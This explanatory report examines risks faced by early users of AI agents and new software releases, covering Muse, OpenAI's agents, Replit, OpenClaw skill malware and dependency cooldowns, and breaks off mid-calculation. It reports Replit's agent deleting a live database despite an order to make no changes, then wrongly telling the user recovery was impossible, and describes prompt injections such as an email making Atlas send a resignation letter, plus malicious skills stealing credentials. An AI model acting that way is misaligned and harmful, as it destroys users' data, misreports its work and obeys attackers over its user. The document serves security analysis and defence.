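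Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real. Ma writes that the stray messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but doesn't say who confirmed it. Users can't tell a leaked balance from an invented one by reading it, though a leak is a serious breach rather than a nuisance. More early users would have produced more complaints, but settling the question takes someone who can check the figures against actual accounts and logs.

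Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that it had already addressed many of the messages. It also said that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one and include some functions unavailable elsewhere. If so, the posts may exaggerate what the public experienced. But the difference would also weaken a clean result from employee testing, because Meta wouldn't be releasing the version that passed. The difference between versions also can't explain the Signal finding, which people outside Meta reproduced.

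None of these reports appears to have slowed the release, which had reached Canada by October. Other companies did more to restrict the agent. Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over agents' use of their data. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent didn't identify itself properly. JPMorgan Chase said it wouldn't let agents into customers' accounts. These companies have commercial as well as safety reasons to keep another company's agent away from their customers.

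### What OpenAI's subscription tiers were for

OpenAI has launched a series of agents since the start of 2025, and the price of a subscription usually determined who could use them first.

| Launch | Agent | First users |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2025 | Operator, which worked in its own browser | US subscribers to Pro, at $200 a month |
| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator | Pro, then Plus and Team within days |
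| October 21, 2025 | Atlas, a browser with an agent mode | Plus, Pro and Business for the agent mode; the browser itself was free |
| July 9, 2026 | ChatGPT Work, for longer projects | Pro, Pro Lite, Enterprise and Edu, ahead of Plus and Business |
| September 29, 2026 | Dots, which work continuously | Pro and Business Premium; some organisations if an administrator agreed |

Releasing a product in this order could reduce risk by keeping the first group small, ration scarce computing capacity, or give people a reason to buy a more expensive plan. These purposes can overlap, but they lead to different choices about who gets access first and how long the others wait.

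The evidence that safety motivated a staged release is strongest for Operator. OpenAI called it a research preview and said it was starting small to keep the rollout safe. ChatGPT Plus subscribers had to wait almost six months, until ChatGPT agent replaced it. OpenAI had reason to be cautious. In its test of an early version on 100 tasks, Operator made 13 errors that caused someone trouble, and 5 of those were irreversible or potentially severe. One was an email to the wrong person, the same kind of mistake as Courier's message to the wrong Maria.

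The staged rollout of ChatGPT agent seems better explained by capacity and pricing than by risk management. Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, got access only a few days after Pro subscribers, too short a time to learn much about rare failures. They could then send the agent 40 messages a month, compared with 400 on Pro. Such a limit reduces computing costs and makes Pro more attractive, but it doesn't distinguish between safe and dangerous requests.

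Enterprise customers got ChatGPT Work before individuals on the cheaper Plus plan, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026). This order is also hard to explain by safety alone, because a company's files are often more sensitive than one person's. Enterprise customers may have better controls and administrators to supervise the agent, but they also pay more.

Dots took longer than ChatGPT agent to reach cheaper plans. On December 2, Fortune reported that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, about nine weeks after the launch. The wait gave OpenAI time to learn from the first users and to add capacity, which Dots need because each one has its own cloud computer and works around the clock. At Meta, chief AI officer Alexandr Wang openly cited computing costs, telling Axios that Muse's paid tiers help to cover them (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*,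 2026).

Capacity and price explain OpenAI's tiers better than safety does, except perhaps for Operator. A company that chose its first users for safety would look for people whom an agent's mistakes would harm least, as Anthropic did when it asked for volunteers without sensitive setups. A high price may well select the opposite group, since people who pay $200 a month are likely to use an agent for important work. Anthropic's pilot combined both kinds of selection, because it was also limited to an expensive plan. Tiers still reduce the number of people exposed at first, whatever the reason for them.

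#### Safety measures outside the tiers

OpenAI built much of its protection into its products. It switched off memory for ChatGPT agent at launch so that an attacker would have less to steal. Atlas had a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts. Willison quotes OpenAI's security chief advising people to use the logged-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, and to avoid vague requests such as asking the agent to review all their email and do whatever is needed. Dots use read-only tools for unsolicited research and need approval to make purchases.

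OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also recommended something close to late adoption when ChatGPT agent launched. He called it experimental, wanted people to adopt such tools slowly, and advised against using it for high-stakes tasks or with much personal information until the company had studied it in real use. This left each subscriber to decide which tasks were safe enough.

Testers kept finding problems after the launches. In December 2025, two months after Atlas came out, OpenAI said that its automated attacker had discovered a new kind of prompt injection. In OpenAI's demonstration, a malicious email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI updated the agent to resist the attack. Later, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced two protections that early Atlas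 subscribers had not had: an optional stricter setting for people at high risk, such as executives, and warning labels on certain features, including some in Atlas.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software for people who may not be able to program. The agent was already on general sale in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was using it to build an application. He told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it then deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

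The agent replied that Lemkin couldn't get the data back, but he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. Rollback could repair this mistake because the data was on Replit's own systems.

The accident happened without an attacker, because an agent with the power to delete live data ignored an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, a similar mistake during development would destroy only test data. Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

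The response was quick partly because Lemkin had a large online audience and described his project day by day, so the news reached Masad without passing through a support queue. Customers without followers may have had similar accidents before July 2025, restored their data and told nobody. Lemkin's accident would then be only the first that became public.

### Failures that leave no record

Published incidents are a biased sample of an agent's failures. A failure enters the record only if someone notices it and makes it public, and journalists are more likely to write about famous products. If a beta tester reports a fault and the developer fixes it the next day, there is usually nothing to publish. Successful early releases therefore leave much less evidence than unsuccessful ones.

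Suppose two developers each have an agent with 100 serious faults. The first runs a careful beta and fixes 90 of them before launch, and newspapers later report 5 of the remaining 10. The second launches with all 100, but its product has so few users that newspapers also report only 5. Someone who counted news stories would conclude that the two launches were equally safe and that the beta had achieved nothing.

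The record for Muse is detailed because employees' posts reached Reuters, many of them from a group that exists to collect complaints. Calculating a failure rate from two dozen complaints would require knowing how many tasks employees gave the agent. Claude in Chrome's record comes mostly from Anthropic, which chose what to publish. These records are not enough to tell whether Muse fails more often than Claude in Chrome.

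Developers sometimes publicise a problem they caught in time. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company has less reason to announce a problem if it can fix it without a delay that customers would notice.

The release histories are better evidence of how failures are discovered than of how common they are. In the cases below, people looking for weaknesses found the security problems, while ordinary users mostly found accidents and unwanted actions. The sample is small and biased, but the pattern makes sense because users encounter accidents while working and rarely have a reason to attack their own agent.

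| Product | First group | What was found | Who found it | Exposure at that time | Did the release slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | 1,000 Max subscribers | Prompt injection succeeded in 11.2% of tests despite new safeguards | Anthropic's testers | Internal use, before the pilot | Yes; general availability came a year later |
| Muse | Meta employees | Users might have broken out of their virtual machines | Meta's engineers | Employees, in the weeks before launch | No; the launch went ahead during repairs |
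| Muse | Meta employees | Exposed photos and unreliable monitoring | Employees | Employees, in launch week | No, though Meta had delayed a release in April |
| Muse | Meta employees | Home address given to a buyer | The seller | US public, third week | No sign of it |
| Muse | Meta employees | Access to Signal messages; stray bank balances | Employees; Reuters and its partners confirmed the Signal access | More than 10 million downloads | No sign of it |
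| Operator | US Pro subscribers | 13 harmful errors in 100 tasks by an early version | OpenAI's testers | Before release | Began with one tier in one country |
| Atlas agent mode | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers | A new kind of prompt injection | OpenAI's automated attacker | Paying subscribers, after two months | No; OpenAI updated the agent |
| Replit's agent | Already on general sale | Deletion of a live database | The customer | All customers | No; Replit changed the product |

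## Do attackers go after the first users?

None of these release histories includes a known criminal attack on an early user. Criminals may have ignored the first users, or attacked them without anyone noticing. The longer record of ordinary software suggests that a new release often has a quiet period before anyone finds a way to attack it. That period may be shorter for agents, because attackers already know many of their components.

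### The honeymoon after a software release

Users report most ordinary bugs soon after a release, while the obvious ones are still there. If security flaws followed the same pattern, the first users would be in the most danger. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) tested whether they do by examining 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and server software.

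They measured the honeymoon period, which is the time between a software release and the first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability in it. The median was 110 days, and the periods ranged from one day to more than three years. Because programs differ in quality and popularity, the researchers also compared this first gap with the gap between the first and second vulnerabilities in the same release. The first gap was longer in 431 releases (62%), which they called a positive honeymoon. The median ratio of the first gap to the second was 1.54.

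If people found flaws at a steady random rate, the first gap would be the longer one about half the time. The 62% is therefore a moderate effect, but it runs in the opposite direction from ordinary bugs. (The 700 releases are also not 700 independent tests, because versions of the same program share code and sometimes flaws.)

Clark and colleagues think the main reason is familiarity. Someone looking for a flaw has to learn how the program works first. Once they have found one, the same knowledge and tools help them find the next, and news of the flaw may lead other people to look for more.

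Reused code shortened the honeymoon. Of the first vulnerabilities, 77% also affected an earlier version, where nobody had reported them. The honeymoon ratio for flaws in new code was almost twice that for inherited flaws. About a fifth of the first vulnerabilities were already public when the new version came out. Accounting for these reduced the median honeymoon to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, so the time from release to the first vulnerability was typically no longer than the time from the first to the second.

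The study records when flaws were publicly disclosed, not when criminals used them. A criminal who finds a flaw in the first week has good reason to keep it secret, so the release would still appear to have a honeymoon. Conversely, a researcher may report a flaw that no criminal ever uses. The 38 programs were also very widely used, which makes them a poor guide to a beta with 1,000 users.

### A flaw within a day

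On November 18, 2025, Google launched Antigravity, a program in which AI agents plan, write and run software. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes a flaw that the security company found within 24 hours and reported on November 19. A malicious project folder could leave a backdoor that ran every time Antigravity started, even after the user uninstalled and reinstalled it. Google closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it about a week after the launch and passed it to the product team.

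Other weaknesses had been discovered before Antigravity was released. Google had built it on code from Windsurf, an earlier coding agent, under a licence that cost about $2.4 billion. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on a security research blog, describes vulnerabilities that its author reported to Windsurf in May 2025. Six months later, Antigravity still had some of them, including ways to steal a user's data.

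Antigravity is only one product, and a Google launch attracts more researchers than most launches. Both accounts come from researchers, and neither describes a criminal attack on a user.

### Why attacks may carry over between agents

If familiarity ends a honeymoon, an agent made from familiar parts should have a short one. Antigravity's familiar parts included Windsurf's code and Gemini, Google's AI model. According to Embrace The Red, Gemini models follow instructions written in invisible characters, and every product built on Gemini inherits this weakness. The author first reported it when Google's chatbot was still called Bard.

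A new agent usually runs on a model that attackers have already had months to study. If ten companies build agents on that model, an attacker who finds wording that fools one agent can try it on the other nine. Even agents built on different models all have trouble telling instructions apart from the other text they read.

Different agents can increasingly use the same add-ons too. A skill is an installable package of instructions or code that gives an agent a new ability. Anthropic introduced a format for skills in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A malicious skill written for one of these products may therefore work in others with little change.

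Attacks that work on one agent don't always work on another, because companies put different safeguards around the same model. New safeguards roughly halved the success rate of test attacks on Claude in Chrome, for example. The Antigravity reports show that some techniques transfer, but not how often. To measure that, testers could take attacks that work on existing agents, try them unchanged on each new agent on its launch day, and publish the share that succeed.

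### Criminals reach OpenClaw's users

The clearest case of criminals attacking recent adopters of an agent involves OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. The programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 under a different name. Users can add skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace.

Skill publishing was flat until mid-January 2026 but surged to hundreds of uploads a day by early February, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to January 27. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counts 28 malicious skills published between January 27 and 29, followed by a much larger wave from January 31. Most posed as useful tools, often for trading cryptocurrency,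 and tricked people into installing software that stole passwords and the keys to their crypto wallets.

Anyone could publish a skill with an account at least a week old on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the criminals didn't need a flaw in OpenClaw itself. OpenSourceMalware found no evidence that any security tool scanned the skills, and its team found a malicious one within minutes of looking. According to Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days*, ClawHub's maintainer admitted that the marketplace couldn't be secured.

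ClawHub removed many of the skills in the following days, and Steinberger added a feature that hid any skill once three users had reported it. But removed skills were easy to replace. After one fake tool was removed on February 3, Snyk found a renamed variant with nearly 100 installations.

The first known malicious skill appeared about nine weeks after OpenClaw was first published, but only about two weeks after skill publishing took off. Attackers seem to have targeted the larger group of users who came later rather than the very first ones. Someone who started in December may well have had a safer first month than someone who started in late January. But an earlier theft could have gone unnoticed, because the first full audit of ClawHub didn't come until the end of January.

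### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

The first audit, *ClawHavoc* (2026) by the security company Koi, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Other researchers soon published very different numbers.

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. They didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged, so the true number was higher. Another audit, *ClawdPwned*, identified 49 skills as likely malicious. Antiy's total of 1,184 is the largest because it covers every skill ClawHub had ever hosted, including those already removed.

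| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, February 1 | 2,857 | 341 | Every skill listed at the time of the audit |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 5 | 3,984 | 76 | Only skills confirmed by hand |
| *ClawdPwned*, early 2026 | 2,556 | 49 | Skills judged likely to be malicious |
| Antiy, February 5 | ClawHub's full history | 1,184 | Includes skills already removed |
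| Koi, February 16 | Over 10,700 | 824 | A later scan of a much larger marketplace |

Koi's count of malicious listings more than doubled in two weeks, but their share fell from 12% to about 8% because the marketplace grew faster.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills from two other marketplaces. This higher figure sometimes appears beside the ones above, but it measures vulnerabilities, many of which were careless mistakes, such as asking for more access than the skill needed. About 5% of the skills contained patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent. The researchers collected their data in December 2025, so some criminals may have been publishing skills before the ClawHub campaign, but automated pattern matches don't confirm attacks.

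Even an accurate count of malicious skills would greatly overstate the number of attackers. Koi traced 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to what appears to be one campaign. Antiy traced the 1,184 it found to 12 accounts, two of which had published 90% of the skills. One account uploaded dozens of near-identical skills under slightly different names. The evidence is consistent with a few organised groups deciding that OpenClaw's users were worth stealing from.

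Nobody has published a reliable count of victims. Antiy reports 14,285 downloads for 60 malicious skills that were still available, but attackers can inflate download numbers, and some people who downloaded a skill may not have followed its instructions.

### Later attacks on skills

ClawHub began scanning new skills after the February reports. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May. A server from the original campaign was also active more than three months after its exposure.

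Listings on the skill marketplace ClawHub rose from 33,399 in March to 65,175 in June, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, September 2026). By June, 78% of them had neither a star nor a comment, so a user considering a skill usually had no visible feedback from earlier users. The three automated scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered.

Xiong and Zhang also compared the scanners with human reviewers on a sample drawn from 276 skills. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst caught 22%. The study didn't count malicious skills, so it can't show whether the danger to users rose or fell after February.

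Every new skill also has its own first users, so a person who has used OpenClaw for six months is still an early user of a skill published this morning.

In July 2026, attackers stole credentials through skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that they uploaded harmless-looking skills, waited for downloads to build up and only then began stealing. The skills were installed more than 1.7 million times, though that is the number of downloads, not of separate victims. If the account is right, the attackers deliberately held off stealing from the first users until more people had installed the skills.

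The wait was probably short, since Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* dates the account's first visible activity to July 2, and its skills were trending by July 11. The account also published two poisoned software packages that month. Defenders spotted each within two hours, but the skills kept trending.

### The attacker's reckoning

A criminal might ignore a small pilot because it offers little money. Suppose an attack succeeds against 1% of an agent's users and earns $50 from each victim. The attacker would make $500 if the agent had 1,000 users and $5 million if it had 10 million. These figures are invented, but the potential income grows with the number of users, while the cost of developing the attack may hardly change.

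An attack makes a profit if

*N* × *s* × *v* > *C*

where *N* is the number of users the attacker can reach, *s* is the share of attempts that succeed with one attempt per user, *v* is the average value of a victim, and *C* is the cost of the attack. In this example, each reachable user is worth 50 cents on average. If the attack costs $10,000 to develop, it needs 20,000 users to break even.

A pilot may not be worth attacking even if the new agent's defences are weak. If 10% of attempts succeed instead of 1%, attacking the pilot's 1,000 users yields $5,000, half of what the attack costs. After launch, defences twenty times as good would cut the success rate to 0.5%, but attacking 10 million users would still yield $2.5 million.

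The attacker also has to find the users. Suppose the pilot's 1,000 volunteers are randomly spread among a billion email users. An attacker who sends a malicious message to a million random addresses would reach one volunteer on average. Once the agent has 10 million users, the same mailing would reach about 10,000 of them.

A small group may be worth attacking if criminals can reuse an existing attack. If they have already paid to develop one for a popular agent and can adapt it for $100, the $500 from the pilot leaves a profit of $400. The ClawHub campaign similarly kept costs down by using ready-made password-stealing software, which rents for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi. Criminals who rent it can also use it against other people.

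Early users may also be unusually valuable targets. About a third of the malicious skills in Koi's first audit posed as cryptocurrency tools, presumably because a stolen wallet can be worth far more than $50. If the average victim is worth $5,000, a pilot of 1,000 people yields $50,000. A spy might attack an entire pilot to reach one government official.

Technical skill doesn't necessarily protect early adopters. Antiy points out that many OpenClaw users were engineers or programmers who would be wary of a strange email attachment but less suspicious of something shared among developers. They were also used to installing extra components to make AI tools work, so a request to install one more seemed normal. Attacks on such users may succeed more often, and each victim may be worth more to the attacker.

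An open marketplace makes it easy for attackers to find users, because people who have the agent come to browse it. Publishing also requires few resources. Li and colleagues note that each attempt on ClawHub took little more than the time needed to prepare a package.

This table works through the different cases, again with invented numbers.

| Case | Users reached | Attempts that succeed | Value per victim | Income | Cost | Result |
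|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, new attack | 1,000 | 1% | $50 | $500 | $10,000 | $9,500 loss |
| Full launch, new attack | 10 million | 1% | $50 | $5 million | $10,000 | $4.99 million profit |
| Pilot, reused attack | 1,000 | 1% | $50 | $500 | $100 | $400 profit |
| Pilot with valuable users, new attack | 1,000 | 1% | $5,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 profit |
| Small agent with an open marketplace | 1,000 | 5% | $50 | $2,500 | $100 | $2,400 profit |

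Criminals may pass up a profitable attack on a pilot if they could spend the same week attacking a more popular product. A $400 profit is unlikely to tempt anyone who can reach millions of people elsewhere, though the attack becomes more attractive if it runs automatically against every new agent.

### Researchers usually have reasons to come first

Security researchers may look for flaws to build a reputation, win customers for their company or earn a reward. They don't depend on stealing from users, so a small user base matters less to them. When Google turned down Mindgard's report, it said that only the first report of a vulnerability qualifies for its reward programme. This rule encourages researchers to start work on launch day.

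As far as anyone knows, skills followed this order. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. Li and colleagues recount that in December, researchers at the security group Cato CTRL demonstrated that a skill could run ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The first known criminal campaign followed in late January 2026.

The risk to early users depends heavily on who finds a flaw first. Mindgard reported its findings to Google, and a developer who receives such a report can protect everyone, whereas the people behind the ClawHub campaign stole from users. Research can still increase the danger if its details become public before the developer fixes the flaw, as happened with Antigravity.

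Some research also reaches people who never agreed to take part. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security made a skill, advertised it on Instagram, and used it to gain control of more than 26,000 agents. Li and colleagues describe the audience as non-technical professionals, including designers and marketers. The skill format had been introduced eight months earlier, so these were later, less technical users, and a criminal could probably have reached them too.

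Anyone estimating how soon attackers arrive should record who the attackers were. Antigravity's honeymoon lasted less than a day if researchers count as attackers, but it may have lasted much longer if only criminals count.

### Invited pilots and viral launches

OpenClaw had no invite-only first stage. Anyone could install it, its sudden fame drew criminals' attention, and anyone with an account at least a week old could offer its users a skill. Its history is a good reason to be careful about installing strangers' skills in a popular new agent, but it is much weaker evidence that thieves target people who join an invite-only pilot.

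Anthropic's first 1,000 Claude in Chrome users were harder to target. There was no public list of them, though volunteers could have identified themselves by posting about their access. A criminal could also have hidden instructions on a popular website and hoped one of the agents would visit. Anthropic hasn't said whether anyone tried.

A canary release may be harder still to target, because even its users may not know they have the new version. A pilot with well-known companies is easier to target, especially if the developer names them in a press release. These companies may also have more worth stealing than the general public does.

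The number of users alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an early release will attract criminals. A pilot with 1,000 cryptocurrency traders and an open skill marketplace could be worth attacking from the first day, while one with 1,000 anonymous volunteers and no outside add-ons gives criminals little to exploit.

### The data that would settle the question

To compare the risk to early and later users, developers would need to publish attack figures for each group of users who started at the same stage. The figures should include how many attacks the agents encountered, how many succeeded, and a measure of exposure, such as the number of emails and web pages the agents read. Developers should count researchers' tests separately from criminal attacks.

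The answer can depend on whether risk is measured per user or per skill installed. Suppose 5% of the people who joined OpenClaw in January installed a malicious skill in their first month, compared with 0.5% of those who joined in May. The risk per user would have been ten times as high for the January group. But if they had also installed ten times as many skills each, the risk per skill would have been about the same.

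ClawHub's public download numbers aren't detailed enough to settle this. Xiong and Zhang had only a running total for each skill, which doesn't show when people installed it or how long they had been using OpenClaw. If the marketplace's operators have dated installation records, they could match them with users' start dates and publish the totals without naming anyone.

A developer running an invited pilot could test whether criminals single out early users. It could choose the first users at random from a waitlist and, with everyone's consent, count the malicious emails sent to them and to people still waiting. If the people with access received many more, someone would be targeting them, whereas similar numbers would mean the attackers were probably sending messages indiscriminately. The developer should count failed attacks too, because otherwise, if a strong safeguard blocked most attacks,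 it would look as if criminals weren't interested.

One pilot would probably see too few attacks to give a clear answer, so several developers would need to pool their figures.

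## Does waiting protect the user who waits?

Waiting to install a new release helps only if somebody else finds its problems in the meantime. The closest test comes from software packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries and build into their own programs. Criminals often publish malicious versions of popular packages, and researchers have recorded how long many of them lasted. Some programmers now wait a few days before installing anything new.

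### How a poisoned package spreads

An attack often starts with a stolen account. A criminal who tricks just one of a package's maintainers into giving up a login can publish malware under the name of a package that thousands of projects already rely on. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, publishing a new version takes seconds, and anyone can install it immediately.

In September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, these versions rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any browser app that loaded them. They were available for about two hours.

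Many victims never decide to install a malicious version of a package. A project's settings often accept any compatible newer version, and bots such as GitHub's Dependabot propose new versions to the project. On March 31, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of axios, an npm package with over 100 million downloads a week. This version gave the attacker remote access to machines that installed it. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* found that Dependabot upgraded the first public project five minutes after the malicious version was published.

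At least 895 public projects switched to a malicious version of axios. GitGuardian could still examine 527 of them, and in 214 the change had arrived as a pull request, a proposed edit that someone normally reviews. Bots opened 154 of these pull requests, and projects accepted 95 of those, 50 without any human involvement. In one project, the malicious version reached the main code 56 minutes after its publication.

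A cooldown is the minimum age a release must reach before it can be installed. With a three-day cooldown, the package manager ignores any version published in the last three days and installs the most recent one left. According to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), the malicious axios versions were discovered about three hours after their release. A project with a 12-hour cooldown would have stayed on the earlier version until the danger had passed.

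Some older software distributors already have a delay like this. Debian, a version of Linux, first puts a new package in an "unstable" collection and moves it to "testing" after 2 to 10 days, according to Andrew Nesbitt's survey of cooldowns across programming tools. Registries such as npm have no such stage, so users have to create their own delay.

### What a cooldown would have blocked

In November 2025, William Woodruff made an influential case for cooldowns after reviewing ten attacks. Eight of them could do damage for less than a week. Woodruff concluded that a seven-day cooldown would have kept most of the attacks from reaching end users, and that 14 days would have stopped all but one, a backdoor in the compression tool xz that took five weeks to discover.

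Eight of the ten attacks Woodruff picked had windows under a week, but ten is a small sample. Even if Woodruff had picked them at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

GitHub describes a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. The review found that registries removed several of the best-known malicious releases within hours, and that a cooldown could have filtered out "the majority" of these short-lived releases, though GitHub doesn't give a count. In July 2026, Dependabot began waiting three days by default before proposing a routine update (Willison, 2026).

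Few projects had chosen to wait before that. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that only 135 had ever set a cooldown by the end of April 2026. The most common cooldown was seven days. Another project had misspelled the setting, so its four-day cooldown had no effect.

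Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) found that half of the organisations it studied had used a library within a day of its release, yet the median library was 278 days behind its latest major version. Both can be true because an organisation may use hundreds of libraries and update only some of them promptly. Among organisations using npm, 1.6% had used at least one malicious package in 2025.

#### Reconstructions and trials

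The reviews by Woodruff and GitHub reconstruct what a cooldown would have done in known attacks. They can't include undiscovered attacks, which a short wait is least likely to stop. In *on dependency cooldowns*, the blogger insanitybit (2025) also objects that the attackers in Woodruff's review expected their targets to update quickly. Nobody knows how they would have behaved if most targets had waited (see the next section).

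A trial could at least measure the benefit under present conditions. GitHub or a similar company could assign a cooldown to a random half of willing organisations and count how many in each half installed a malicious package. Suppose the cooldown cut the share of organisations that did so each year from 1.6% to 0.4%. By the formula for comparing two versions of an agent, a trial with about 1,100 organisations in each group, which is small for a company of GitHub's size, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

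Without trials, recommended waits vary widely. *RubyGems adds dependency cooldowns to counter supply chain attacks* (Cimpanu, 2026) mentions a guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that advised developers to wait at least three hours. The security company Snyk holds back its automatic upgrades for 21 days and doesn't let customers change the period.

#### Ways around a cooldown

A cooldown on an update bot doesn't cover packages that a programmer or an AI agent installs directly. GitGuardian helped investigate an incident where a coding agent updated an experimental project's list of package versions and so downloaded malware hidden in LiteLLM, a package for working with language models. The project was outside the company's normal monitoring, and someone noticed the malware only because the machine was unusually busy. GitGuardian recommends setting a cooldown in every package manager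 on a machine, including unused ones, because an agent may choose a different one than its user would.

The date a tool checks can also be misleading. For one type of component, Dependabot uses the date when the author finished the code, so code finished 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown. That code may have had no users outside the project until yesterday.

Waiting also does little about backdoors designed to stay dormant, or about accidental security flaws that nobody notices for years.

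### The danger in the old version

A user who waits keeps running the old version, which may contain a flaw that the new one repairs. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, studied this problem for security patches, the updates that repair such flaws. A patch may itself be faulty, but the chance of an undiscovered fault falls as other people install it without trouble. Meanwhile, the chance of a break-in through the unrepaired flaw rises as attackers learn how to use it. An administrator should install the patch at the earliest time *t* when

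*f*(*t*) × *R* + *I* ≤ *b*(*t*) × *D*

Here *f*(*t*) is the chance that the patch is faulty, *R* is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, and *I* is the cost of installing the patch. The chance of a break-in is *b*(*t*), and the cost of recovering from one is *D*. A site that attackers target heavily, or that can test patches itself, should patch sooner.

To estimate *f*(*t*), Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Of the 112 with a patch, 20 (18%) had a patch that the vendor later revised or withdrew. Half of these problems came to light within 17.5 days, although one took 500. (Vendors reissued 19 of the 20 patches, and 3 of the replacements were faulty too.)

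Discoveries of faulty patches slowed noticeably after 10 days and again after 30, so the researchers suggested patching at one of those points. That advice rests almost entirely on data from only 20 faulty patches. The researchers had no general figures for the chance of a break-in, so each administrator had to estimate it.

*Software Updates Strategies* (2022) compared update strategies using data on real campaigns by sophisticated hacking groups from 2008 to 2020. Updating immediately gave the lowest chance of compromise. The odds of compromise were about five times as high if updates came later in the month and the attackers always struck first. Waiting until a flaw appeared in the CVE catalogue required about an eighth as many updates.

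*Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) found that a company that tested every new release for a month before installing it was about as likely to be compromised as one that updated only to fix published flaws. An organisation that can't update immediately may therefore lose little security by skipping routine releases and installing only those that fix published flaws.

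### How quickly attackers use a known flaw

Attackers are much faster now than when Beattie and colleagues gave their advice. Google's researchers found that the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw it repairs fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before a patch was available. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could greatly lower this average, so most attacks may not begin a week early.

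Other measurements also suggest that exploitation often begins soon after disclosure. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company Rapid7's report on the third quarter of 2026. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes a public tracker in which the median time from disclosure to the first known exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to four hours in 2024. Part of that fall may come from the method, because older flaws have had more time to be exploited and enter the data. A flaw disclosed in 2024 that criminals first use in 2029 can't be counted yet.

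AI is probably making attackers faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. In late August 2026, an operator used AI agents to write exploits for two flaws in print-management software four days after the flaws were disclosed. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, report that the campaign broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. A school that waited seven days to install a fix would still have been exposed.

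Attackers may not need the details of a flaw to exploit it. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes someone whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch.

These times cover only flaws that attackers exploit, and most flaws are never exploited. Rapid7 (2026) confirmed that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The CVE catalogue gained more than 48,000 entries in 2025, so these were about 1 in 330. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports a similarly low share for flaws found by AI. The daily risk of keeping the old version may be tiny for an ordinary update, but it could be high from the first hour if the update fixes one of the 146 exploited vulnerabilities.

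### Working out the best wait

Suppose a new release is malicious with a chance of 1 in 10,000, and that a malicious release is still undetected after *T* days with a chance of *e*^(−*T*). That means 37% remain undetected after one day and 5% after three. Suppose too that the old version has a flaw the new one repairs, and that attackers exploit it with a chance of 1 in 100,000 a day. The total risk of waiting *T* days is approximately

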